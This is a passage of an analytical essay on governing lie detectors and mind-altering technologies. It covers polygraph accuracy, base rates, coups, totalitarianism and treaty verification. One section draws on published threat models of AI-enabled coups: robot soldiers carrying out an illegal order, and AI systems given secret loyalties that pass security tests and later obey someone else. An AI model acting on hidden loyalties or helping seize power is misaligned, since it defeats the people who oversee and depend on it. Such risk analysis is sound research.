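# Governing lie detection and technologies that change beliefs or preferences

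## What lie detection and mind-changing technologies are

Lie detection is the attempt to find out, from a person's body, brain or behaviour, whether they believe what they are saying. Belief-altering and preference-altering technologies reliably change what people believe or want. So far, these technologies and lie detection exist only in weak forms. The best-known lie detector, the polygraph, dates from about 1921 and records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The psychologist Ben Denkinger, in Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?*, puts its accuracy at roughly 75% for guilty people and 57% for truthful ones. Advertising, sermons, psychiatric drugs and chatbots sometimes change what some people believe or want.

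Tools that almost never failed would matter far more. A contributor to Edge, an online magazine of ideas, expects dependable lie detectors to arrive well before mind reading, because a detector only has to establish whether people report their thoughts honestly. He imagines the equipment hidden behind the panelling of courtrooms and boardrooms. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a research agenda on very fast technological growth, lists powerful lie detection and extremely powerful persuasion among the technologies that might arrive before governments know how to handle them.

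Nobody has built such tools yet, so the evidence comes from weaker ones that police forces, courts, employers and border agencies have bought, banned or both. For each tool, it matters why people adopted or restricted it and whether the rule would still make sense if the tool worked, since a ban based only on a device's errors would no longer be justified once someone fixed them.

### Three things a detector might find

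Suppose a minister tells a parliamentary committee that a dam is sound. One check is whether the dam is sound, which engineers can establish without access to her mind. Another is whether she believes what she says. A third is whether she recognises something she claims never to have seen, such as the cover of an inspection report that warned of cracks.

Only the check on her belief is lie detection. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to someone else so that they will believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest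 him. A perfect fact-checker would have passed the prisoner's statement, but a perfect lie detector would have flagged it, and guards who trusted the detector would not have gone to the cemetery.

So even a perfect detector of lies lets a good deal of falsehood through:

- Sincere error passes. If the minister's staff gave her a bad report and she believed it, she is wrong about the dam and she is not lying.
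- Self-deception passes for the same reason. A politician who has talked himself into his own excuse believes it by the time he repeats it to others.
- Evasive wording passes. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, and she also went out with him the night before.

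A person who says nothing also passes, because they have made no statement. An examiner can make evasions like Mary's much harder by asking a narrower question ("Did you see Valentino last night?") and insisting on a yes or no answer. How much a perfect detector reveals therefore depends heavily on who may ask the questions, what they may ask, and whether the other person may refuse to answer.

A device that measured only disbelief would also flag statements that are not lies. An actor on stage says things he does not believe, and so does a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" when both understand this as a polite refusal. They are not lying, because they do not mean to be believed.

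No existing device measures disbelief directly. Ben-Shakhar (2012) writes in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* that no bodily response is specific to lying, and that honest suspects also react strongly when a police officer asks whether they committed the crime. In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, the law professor Henry Greely divides the polygraph's inference into two links, from bodily signs to anxiety and from anxiety to deception. The result means little unless both links are strong.

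The concealed information test avoids this difficulty by checking for recognition. The examiner asks a series of multiple-choice questions about the crime (was the stolen item a gold watch, a diamond ring or a pearl necklace?) and looks for a consistently stronger response to the true detail. An innocent person should not be able to tell the true detail from the others. With five alternatives per question, they would have a 1 in 5 chance of responding most strongly to the true one, and about a 1 in 15,600 chance of doing so on six questions in a row. The test loses this protection against false positives if the details have leaked through the press or earlier interrogations. Recognition also doesn't prove guilt or even deceit, since a witness would recognise the stolen item too.

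Researchers who build lie detectors for AI language models also have to distinguish false statements from statements the speaker disbelieves. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that a model's false statement might come from error or uncertainty, so a tester has to establish what the model believes before calling the statement a lie. The paper also notes that several states of belief could produce the same output.

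### How often a flag is right

A lie detector's results for a group of people depend on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of liars it flags. Specificity is the share of truthful people it clears. The base rate is the share of liars among the people tested.

None of the three is what an employer or a judge most wants to know, which is the chance that a flagged person is lying. Bayes' rule gives it. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $b$ for the base rate:

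$$P(\text{lying} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the share of tested people who lie and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are truthful but flagged by mistake.

If a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity tests a million people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is lying, it flags 990 of the 1,000 liars. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 truthful people, or 9,990. About 9% of the 10,980 people flagged are therefore lying. If sensitivity and specificity were both 99.99%, the detector would flag practically all the liars and only about 100 truthful people, so about 91% of the people flagged would be lying.

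| Liars among those tested | Sensitivity and specificity | Liars flagged per million tested | Truthful people flagged per million tested | Share of flagged people who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The last row is realistic. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a panel of American scientists for the National Research Council, mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. At that base rate, a detector that errs once in 10,000 tests would still accuse about ten loyal agents for each spy. The panel also compared two uses of a much less accurate test. If it were given to suspects with an even chance of guilt, 81% of those who failed would be deceptive, compared with 0.4% if it were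 given to employees of whom 1 in 1,000 was a threat.

What counts as "near-perfect" therefore depends on the use. 99% accuracy is very good for questioning one suspect who, on other evidence, is as likely to be guilty as not. For mass screening, the rate of false alarms has to be small compared with the base rate. If 1 person in 1,000 is lying and a government wants 99 out of 100 flags to be right, the detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 truthful people. Sensitivity matters much less here. If a detector had 99.99% specificity but missed half the liars, about 83% of the people it flagged would still be lying, though there is a separate danger that the liars it missed would be certified as honest.

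*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (Balayla, 2020) describes a paradox in medical screening, where a test that leads to effective treatment makes the disease rarer and so makes a positive result less trustworthy. Deterrence would presumably have the same effect on lie detection. If the 99.99% detector deterred nine in ten liars, leaving 1 liar in every 10,000 people, half of the people it flagged would be truthful.

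If the 99% detector's errors were independent, testing flagged people again would raise the share of liars from 9% among those flagged once to about 91% among those flagged twice. The errors may well not be independent, because whatever made a truthful person look deceptive the first time, such as an anxious temperament, is likely to be there the second time.

Verifying that a detector is this accurate would also be hard. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 truthful people, a laboratory would have to test about 300,000 people it knew to be truthful and get no false alarms. The largest of the twelve brain-scanning studies that Greely reviewed had 31 subjects.

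### Ways of changing a mind

Tools that change minds differ in their route (how they reach the person) and their target (a belief or a preference). Most of the examples below are familiar and have weak effects. Here, "technology" means a tool that would do the same things reliably.

| Route | Changing a belief | Changing a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and argument | A weather forecast convinces a walker that it will rain | A friend's account of how farmers raise veal puts a diner off it |
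| Deception and manipulation | Fake reviews convince a traveller that a hotel is good | A shop's false countdown clock makes a customer want a coat now |
| Drugs | Alcohol convinces a driver that he is fit to drive | Nicotine makes a smoker want the next cigarette |
| Devices acting on the brain | None in everyday use | A magnetic coil against the scalp weakens a smoker's craving |

The border between the first two routes is the hardest to draw, but a law against manipulation has to draw it somewhere. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes, but they have not agreed on a definition, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. A workable definition is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses.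 It has to include exploiting weaknesses because some manipulation relies on the person's reasoning. For example, a candidate may scatter scripture through his speeches so that religious voters will reason from what they hear and take him for one of their own. Someone can also manipulate using only true statements and valid arguments, by leaving out the fact that would have changed the listener's mind.

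Beliefs and preferences are also hard to separate. A hiker who comes to believe that a bridge is rotten stops wanting to cross it, though what she fundamentally cares about hasn't changed. A rough test is whether correcting the belief would bring back the old preference. If the hiker learns that the bridge is safe, she wants to cross it again. But a smoker who has lost his craving probably wouldn't regain it if he were told that cigarettes are exactly as he remembers them.

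The usual remedies for deception (disclosure, correction, a right of reply) all work on beliefs, so they would do little about a changed preference. Asking people afterwards whether they mind the change is also a weak safeguard, since someone with new preferences may sincerely approve of having them.

Technologies that change beliefs can also undermine lie detection. A spy who has been made to believe her own cover story is no longer lying when she tells it, so she would pass even a perfect lie detector test. A government that relies on lie detection therefore has reason to worry about others having tools that alter beliefs.

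### Political and epistemic power

Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, and to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done. Epistemic power is the ability to shape what other people believe or can find out. According to *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), a large part of epistemic power is the ability to control the flow of evidence by supplying it, withholding it, or discouraging others from supplying it. Another part is the ability to raise or lower someone else's credibility, as a teacher does by praising one pupil's answers in front of the class.

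A trusted lie detector would give its owner both kinds of power. The owner could publish the results as evidence or withhold them, and a published failure could ruin a witness whom everyone had previously believed. Much would depend on who may test whom. A detector that ministers can use on journalists, but not the reverse, shifts power to ministers. Mind-changing tools combine the two kinds of power more directly, because a ruler who can alter what people want has less need to command them.

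### Where a government can intervene

A government that wants to control such tools can act at five points. Greely's survey of American law supplies examples for lie detection.

- Research. A government can fund experiments, license them or forbid them. Greely would let research continue and prohibit every other use of brain-based lie detection until someone proves that it works.
- Sale. He proposes approval before marketing, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration's control of new drugs. When he wrote, two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were already selling lie detection by brain scan without any such approval. He would apply the same rule to the polygraph but thinks it too well established to uproot.
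- Use. The law can say who may test whom, and for what purpose. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most American employers from making applicants and staff take lie-detector tests. It exempts governments.
- Evidence in court. Federal judges admit scientific evidence only if its method is sound, and on that ground they have generally kept the polygraph out. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), four of the nine Supreme Court justices went further and would have excluded even an extremely reliable polygraph from jury trials, because deciding whom to believe is the jury's job.
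- Rights of the person affected. These include rights to refuse the test, to stay silent and to present a result in one's own defence. How far they would protect anyone is unsettled. The Edge contributor doubts that the American privilege against self-incrimination would stand in the way, given that courts already let the state take blood and saliva from defendants.

Approval before sale and the courts' test of sound method both depend on whether the tool works, so a detector that worked would satisfy them. But the employment law and the four justices' objection would apply however accurate the detector was.

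The same five points of control exist for mind-changing tools, but they fit less well. Drug regulators ask whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims, and a pill that reliably made people loyal to their employer might pass both tests. Argument and ordinary speech are mostly not controlled at the first two points, since free countries do not license people to persuade one another. The remaining options are rules about particular uses and the rights of the person whose mind would be changed.

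## Rulers who could test or instil loyalty

A ruler whom everyone fears has trouble finding out what anyone thinks of him. If criticism leads to prison, his admirers and his enemies will both praise him, so he learns almost nothing from their praise. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more a dictator relies on fear, the less he knows how much support he has. He also can't tell whether giving a general a villa has made the general loyal.

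Another economist, Timur Kuran, calls it preference falsification when people misstate what they want because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten clerks in a ministry all dislike the regime. The first would protest alone. The second and third would each join once two people were protesting, the fourth once three were, and so on up to the tenth, who would join once nine were. One clerk protests and nobody joins him. But if some insult makes the second clerk willing to join a single protester, the third will join them, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. Beforehand, neither the ruler nor the clerks could tell the two cases apart.

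A near-perfect lie detector would let the ruler tell the difference. He could ask each clerk how many protesters it would take, then transfer the second clerk to a distant province. Refusing to answer wouldn't protect them, because he could treat a refusal as a confession. The clerks would still know nothing about one another. The ruler would know far more than he does now, though some answers would be wrong, because people often misjudge their own courage and the detector wouldn't catch sincere mistakes.

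Some of what a ruler learned through lie detection might even help his subjects. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports, which made the famine worse. Officials who expected a lie detector test would have had less reason to inflate their figures.

That assumes the ruler wants to know what people think. The Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than the government had expected, and more than half of adults told the census-takers that they were religious. Stalin's government annulled the census and arrested the statisticians who had run it. Keeping honest answers on file is also dangerous. If the ten clerks' answers leaked, each clerk would learn how ready the others were. A cautious ruler might therefore ask only about plots, not general opinions.

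### A plot of ten officers

Coups are where a detector would help a ruler most, because plotters depend on one another. Suppose a coup needs $n$ officers, the ruler tests each of them once, and the test catches a share $s$ of plotters, with each result independent of the others. The plot goes unnoticed only if the test misses everyone:

$$P(\text{escape}) = (1-s)^n$$

If a plot needs ten officers and the test catches half of plotters, the chance that all ten escape detection is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If the test catches only a fifth of plotters, the chance is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A test far too weak to convict anyone fairly could still make large conspiracies very risky.

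| Officers the plot needs | Chance of escape if the test catches a fifth of plotters | Chance of escape if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |

As the top row shows, a bodyguard acting alone is much more likely to escape detection than a group of officers plotting together. A ruler with a mediocre detector would therefore have less to fear from coups but nearly as much to fear from assassins. He could test people more often, though, and four independent rounds of the weaker test would cut the ten officers' chance of escape from 11% to about 1 in 7,500.

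The assumption of independence makes the detector look more effective than it is, because a plot's leader who discovers a way to beat the test will teach it to the others. If he has a 10% chance of finding a method that always works, the plot has at least a 10% chance of escaping detection, however good the test is against everyone else.

The calculation also leaves out loyal officers. Suppose the army has 10,000 of them and the test wrongly flags 10%. The version that catches half of plotters gives the ruler a list of 1,005 names, of which five are guilty. (American agencies that use polygraphs to hunt for leakers have a similar problem.) If he investigates everyone on the list, he needs a large secret police force, which he also has to trust. If he dismisses them all, he loses a tenth of his loyal officers and frightens the rest. If he tests everyone every year and the errors are independent,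 about 41% of loyal officers would fail at least once in five years. An officer facing those odds has something to gain from a coup even if he had never considered one.

Some rulers would accept losing loyal officers to false alarms. Stalin purged thousands of Red Army officers in 1937 and 1938 on fabricated charges, so a 10% error rate would hardly have stopped him. False alarms restrain a ruler only if he needs the people he would lose, or if someone else can hold him accountable for the mistakes. A near-perfect detector would remove even that restraint, since he would lose only about one loyal officer per 10,000 tests.

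Officers could also turn the same tool against the ruler. A conspiracy is hard to start because any colleague the founder approaches may report him. If each of nine recruits had a 10% chance of doing so, the founder would avoid being reported only about 39% of the time. A private detector would let him check whether a recruit was sincere. The Forethought research agenda notes that accurate lie detection could make some people's commitments credible, which would matter for treaties and presumably for conspiracies. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also said the technology could either build trust between groups or help a regime keep out everyone who isn't a "true believer".

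The ruler still has the advantage, because he can order officers to take the test and the plotters can't. He can also ask officers whether they have ever used a detector on a colleague. The plotters' detector would help them most if it were cheap and easy to hide and the ruler rarely tested people. So a law that let only the state own detectors, which might protect privacy in a democracy, would make an autocrat safer.

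The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the tests, since the head of the testing service could clear his friends and fail his rivals. With a near-perfect detector, the ruler could test ten people himself, have each of them test ten more, and so on, with everyone asked whether they have reported their results honestly. Four levels of testing would reach 10,000 officers. If the detector caught only half of liars, one dishonest tester among the first ten could easily get away with corrupting the results of a thousand officers.

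### Instilling loyalty

A tool that reliably changed beliefs or preferences would spare the ruler most of this sorting. He could treat all 10,000 officers without knowing which ten were plotting, because treating loyal officers would do him no harm beyond the expense of the treatment. False alarms would therefore stop mattering. But if the tool worked on only 99% of people, about 100 officers would be unchanged. They would have few colleagues left to recruit, but some of them might still be plotters, so the ruler would want a lie detector as well.

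The extreme version would combine both tools in one device. Doctors already use implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have decoded some speech and some emotional states from brain recordings. A far more capable implant might record how a person reacted whenever he thought about the ruler, and respond to hostility by causing pain or suppressing his anger. It would work without anyone questioning him, so he could no longer protect himself by staying silent or choosing his words carefully. After treatment, a captured rebel might willingly lead soldiers to his friends.

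Nobody has built anything close to this. Decoding words from a consenting patient who has spent hours helping to train the software is much easier than reading the political attitudes of someone trying to hide them. A government would also have to implant the device in millions of people without provoking a revolt.

Even if the tool worked perfectly, the ruler would have to decide what people should be loyal to. If they are loyal to him personally, that may be of little use to his heir. If they are loyal to an ideology, they may turn on him when he departs from it, as rulers often do. Whoever controls the tool when he dies could direct everyone's loyalty to himself, so rivals for the succession would fight over it. Officers who couldn't think badly of the ruler would presumably also be poor at telling him that his plans were bad.

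### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments demand complete subservience from their subjects, and most have lasted only a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asked whether this is inherent in such regimes or was a lucky accident, and he posted parts of his answer in *What the Future Holds* on Bet On It. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, while regimes that didn't lose a war tended to soften when the leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to live fairly normal lives again and began moving towards a market economy.

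Caplan's explanation is that the next generation of leaders loses faith in the cause when it sees how the rest of the world lives. A regime can prevent this by shutting its future leaders off from other countries, but it then falls dangerously far behind those countries. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that helps solve the problem of succession and political moves towards world government. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would see no better-off neighbours.

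A lie detector could help the party choose a loyal successor, but it couldn't ensure that he stayed loyal. The party could test each candidate for the leadership and reject anyone who had lost faith. That might have kept out Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin three years after his death, if he was already hiding his doubts while Stalin was alive. Gorbachev might well have passed, because by most accounts he was a sincere communist who wanted to repair the Soviet system when the party chose him in 1985. A candidate who passes may change his mind later, when he holds the top job and nobody can order him to take another test.

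Caplan also generalises from very few regimes, and North Korea, one of the survivors, fits only half of his argument. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice without the regime softening much, despite having one of the world's richest countries next door. It did this through isolation and terror, without new technology. But the country fell far behind, as Caplan would predict.

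His estimate is that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. (The early 80,000 Hours profile reported this as a 5% risk of perpetual totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than he made.) A later version, by 80,000 Hours, quotes the conditions under which he would change the number:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
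|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

None of these conditions concerns lie detection, but they suggest how Caplan might think about it. He estimates that the same screening technology is about three times as dangerous under government control as in private hands, while the number of countries changes the danger by a factor of 250. He admits to a good deal of guesswork, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he told readers who feared for their own future that they were taking him too seriously.

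His low figure for a world of many countries depends on people in dictatorships comparing their lives with those of people elsewhere and drawing conclusions. If a ruler could fix his subjects' loyalty directly, such comparisons would no longer threaten him. He could then rule one country for a very long time, even beside freer and richer neighbours, with nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Over time, dictatorships like this could replace most free countries. If each free country has a 1% chance per year of falling to a dictator, and each dictatorship has a 5% chance per year of ending, about 83% of countries will be free in the long run. But if dictatorships never end, only about 37% of the countries that began free will still be free after a century, and about 5% after three centuries.

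Those rates are made up, and the premise that a dictatorship could last for ever is the most speculative part of the argument. Loyal subjects don't prevent bankruptcy, crop failure or a war between the ruler's heirs. Free countries might also act together once they saw that each loss was permanent.

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Dafoe (2018) names "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and he doesn't make it depend on world government either. Advanced lie detection comes first in his list of things that could enable it, ahead of social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors. He suggests that power could shift from the public to elites, and especially to leaders, which would leave democracies vulnerable to takeover from within. To show how little warning there might be, he describes a scenario in which an AI laboratory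 realises it could have a set of superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, and lie detection is the first ability he lists. Dafoe presents all this as a possibility to investigate, and he warns in his preface that a focus on extreme risks doesn't necessarily mean they are likely.

80,000 Hours puts the risk of permanent rule over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's estimate works out at about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. The two estimates are surprisingly close, but I would not read much into that.

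 Raising the last guess from 5% to 20% would quadruple the 80,000 Hours total, and no evidence rules that out.

### Machines in place of loyal people

Lie detectors and loyalty treatments matter to a ruler because he needs other people. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this spreads power through society. In an example from the earlier Forethought agenda, Alice wants to launch a coup but can't count on her subordinate Bob, who can see that the situation is extraordinary and decide for himself whether to obey. She wouldn't need Bob if she commanded AI systems trained to follow her orders without question.

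Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that large projects have until now needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince workforces like these that the project is at least acceptable. AI workers would need no convincing, and they could also replace people who went on strike against a new regime.

One of Forethought's scenarios shows how this could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. A country's military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order, part of the robots' training favours carrying it out.

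Robot soldiers might also let a ruler rely on a lie detector that is too inaccurate for screening a human army. Instead of testing 10,000 officers, he might only have to test the 20 engineers who could retrain the robots. At the same 10% error rate, he would wrongly suspect two engineers instead of 1,000 officers.

The ruler would still have an information problem, though, because he would need to know whether the machines were loyal to him. Forethought warns that a developer or a foreign government could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they pass security tests but later obey someone else. Testing ten officers gives ten separate chances to catch a plot, but 10,000 copies of one AI system share the same hidden flaw. If a test has a 50% chance of finding that flaw and testing more copies adds nothing, the plot has a 50% chance of escaping, compared with 0.1% for the officers.

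AI might solve the succession problem more completely than a lie detector could, by removing the need for a human successor who might lose faith in the dictator's goals. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Many copies of the system and error-correcting software would keep those goals from changing.

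All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. It also assumes that governments would give such systems control of their weapons. Hadshar writes that competition between developers could instead put equally powerful AI in many hands, and that AI could make government more transparent or direct democracy easier.

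Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power, so it wants them in place before AI systems can meaningfully help a coup.

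## Promises and public claims that could be checked

Rival governments, inspectors or voters could also use lie detection to question the people who hold power. This might help those people as well as constrain them. A president who sincerely promises not to build a banned weapon gains little if other countries can't tell that she means it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, cites a standard theory in international relations that countries can't avoid war indefinitely, even when they would all prefer peace, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to it.

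Suppose a treaty is worth $G$ to a country if the other side keeps it, and costs the country $L$ if the other side cheats. Signing makes sense only if the country's confidence $p$ in the other side is high enough:

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a country is deciding whether to sign a treaty, and the other side's cheating would hurt it three times as much as compliance would help it. It needs to be more than 75% confident that the other side will comply, so at 60% it stays out. Now suppose the other side's leader says during a lie detector test that she intends to comply, and the test passes 90% of sincere leaders and 10% of liars. If she passes, the country's confidence rises to about 93%, and it can sign. A test this crude would be useless for finding spies, but it is accurate enough to change a decision that was already close.

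Agreements about AI might need a much more accurate test. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that a state only a few months ahead in AI could end up many technological generations ahead if AI systems sped up the design of their successors. It might then be strong enough to ignore any punishment for breaking the agreement. If being cheated cost a country 250 times what the treaty was worth, it would need to be 99.6% confident that the other side was honest, and the test could clear no more than about 1 liar in 185.

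### What inspectors could ask

Inspectors could also ask about present facts, since a later change of mind can't make those answers false, as it can with a promise. Their hardest problem is finding undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, especially before the 1990s, focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon.

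AI research could be even harder to find. Shulman and Armstrong point out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verifying a ban would take extremely intrusive monitoring of these people and computers throughout each country. Computers have since become easier to monitor in one respect, because the largest AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman suggested lie detection as one of several advanced methods for making such agreements transparent.

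Inspectors could look for a secret AI laboratory by testing a random sample of researchers. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, 200 of whom work in such a laboratory, and each year inspectors pick 100 at random and ask them, during a lie-detection test, whether they know of any undeclared project. If the test catches half of liars, each interview has about a 1% chance of exposing the laboratory. The inspectors would have a 63% chance of exposing it in the first year and about a 95% chance within three years. They would probably get false alarms too, but they could check each one by visiting the suspected site. The method depends on a list of researchers' names, and a government hiding a laboratory could leave its staff off that list.

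Governments have a legitimate reason to dislike such interviews, because monitoring that reveals compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities. For example, a general who answers questions about undeclared missiles might reveal where the declared ones are weakly defended. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and says the harm to security may well outweigh the benefits of a deal.

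A lie detector could ease the trade-off between checking a promise and protecting other secrets. Forethought suggests that better information technology might establish a key fact, such as whether someone is building a bomb, without recording or leaking anything else. A yes-or-no answer to a question that both sides agreed on in advance reveals less than an inspection of a military base. A general who took the test would still have to trust the examiner to ask only that question.

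None of this helps if one side wants to cheat. Verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine. But a lie detector could make possible agreements that both sides would like to keep but neither dares to sign.

### Credible threats

The same technology would let a leader prove that a threat is serious. Forethought warns that this could create new risks of brinkmanship, in which each side pushes towards disaster and hopes the other will give way. It cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to war was "between 1 in 3 and even".

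Suppose a government threatens war unless its neighbour hands over an island. The neighbour would lose 10 by giving up the island and 100 in a war. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the threat is serious, its expected loss from refusing is 5, so it refuses. If the leader who made the threat then passes a lie detector test and the neighbour's estimate rises to 90%, its expected loss from refusing is 90, so it gives up the island.

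The neighbour could protect itself by being the first to prove that it would never give way. So the advice from traditional game theory, as Forethought summarises it, is to commit to something crazy before your opponent does. If both leaders sincerely commit at about the same time, they end up in a war that neither wanted.

A detector would confirm a leader's threat only if the leader intended to carry it out, and it may be hard to form such an intention on purpose. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) illustrates the difficulty with a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. Since you know you will have no reason to drink once the money is yours, it isn't clear that you can intend to.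 A calculating leader who threatened a war that would ruin his own country might fail the detector's test for the same reason, while a vengeful leader might pass easily. Detectors could therefore favour the leaders whom others have most reason to fear.

Governments might agree to verify promises but not threats, but some statements are both, such as "I promise not to invade if you hand over the island." Forethought gives the example of a broader norm against doing something specifically because someone else doesn't want it. This would rule out most blackmail, but Forethought recognises that it might also rule out sanctions and perhaps criminal punishment. It says the theory of how to behave when strong commitments are possible is undeveloped.

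### Sincere today

A leader who passes a test may still break her promise later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a high-stakes example, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, a rival might attack first to stop the United States from gaining that lead.

One option, called tying hands, is to attach a penalty to breaking a promise. A president could, for instance, publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty and stake her reputation on it. But the gains from dominating the world might far outweigh the loss of reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. An aggressive government could therefore make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

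A lie detector would catch that government while it was still pretending. It would help much less with what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, in which new officials replace old ones and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. If a sincere leader has a 5% chance each year of changing her mind, the chance that she still means her promise after ten years is about 60%. American presidents normally can't serve that long, so a promise about the distant future is mostly about what somebody else will do.

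Patell and Guest's other option is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it very hard or impossible for a country to threaten its rivals' survival. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but they consider the strongest versions speculative.

| Measure | If the leader is lying | If she later changes her mind | If a successor takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | She can wait and break it | Breaking it costs her some reputation | The successor may feel less bound by it |
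| Lie detector test | The test exposes her | The test gives no warning unless she takes it again | Nobody knows until the successor takes it |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Her intentions hardly matter | The guarantee still holds | The guarantee still holds |

Annual tests would help with the middle row. A leader who had changed her mind would have to fail the next test or refuse it, so the treaty would need to specify what happens after a refusal. For AI, a year between tests might be too long if a lead of a few months could be decisive. But Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt that dominance is possible, or may expect to catch up. A measure that made them somewhat more confident for a few years could be enough to prevent a war.

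A leader can also pass a lie detection test while making a false claim because her subordinates have kept her ignorant. In April 1961, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, denied that his country was behind an air raid on Cuba. He believed this because his government had misled him with the CIA's cover story. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing the people who would have to know, such as weapons engineers and budget officials. They could also ask the leader whether she has arranged not to be told something. That would expose a leader who chose not to know, but not one whose staff deceived her on their own initiative.

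A dictator can treat a clerk's refusal to take a lie detection test as a confession, but nobody can order a head of government to take one. A rival can infer rather little from a leader's refusal, because honest leaders also have secrets to protect and may refuse for that reason. A refusal would be damning if every honest leader agreed to the test.

### A device both sides trust

If American engineers built the only detector, China would have to consider that it might clear American liars. The same problem arises within a country. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman says that if AI advisers are to settle factual disputes between political parties, each party must be able to verify, itself or through people it trusts, that an adviser is honest. He imagines computer scientists on the left and right building systems separately and getting the same answers. Rival governments could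 likewise each build a lie detector and use it to examine both leaders.

Governments could also build one device together. *Commitment and credibility* describes an arbiter that several AI systems of similar ability build jointly, so that none can secretly bias it. But building the device together would let each government study it closely, and whatever it learned could help it coach its own leader to pass.

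Even a device that everyone trusted would sometimes accuse an honest leader. If ten leaders took a test every year for 20 years, and the test wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 87%. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 2%. If a treaty treated a single failed test as proof of cheating, a false accusation could cause the crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

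### Politicians who lie more

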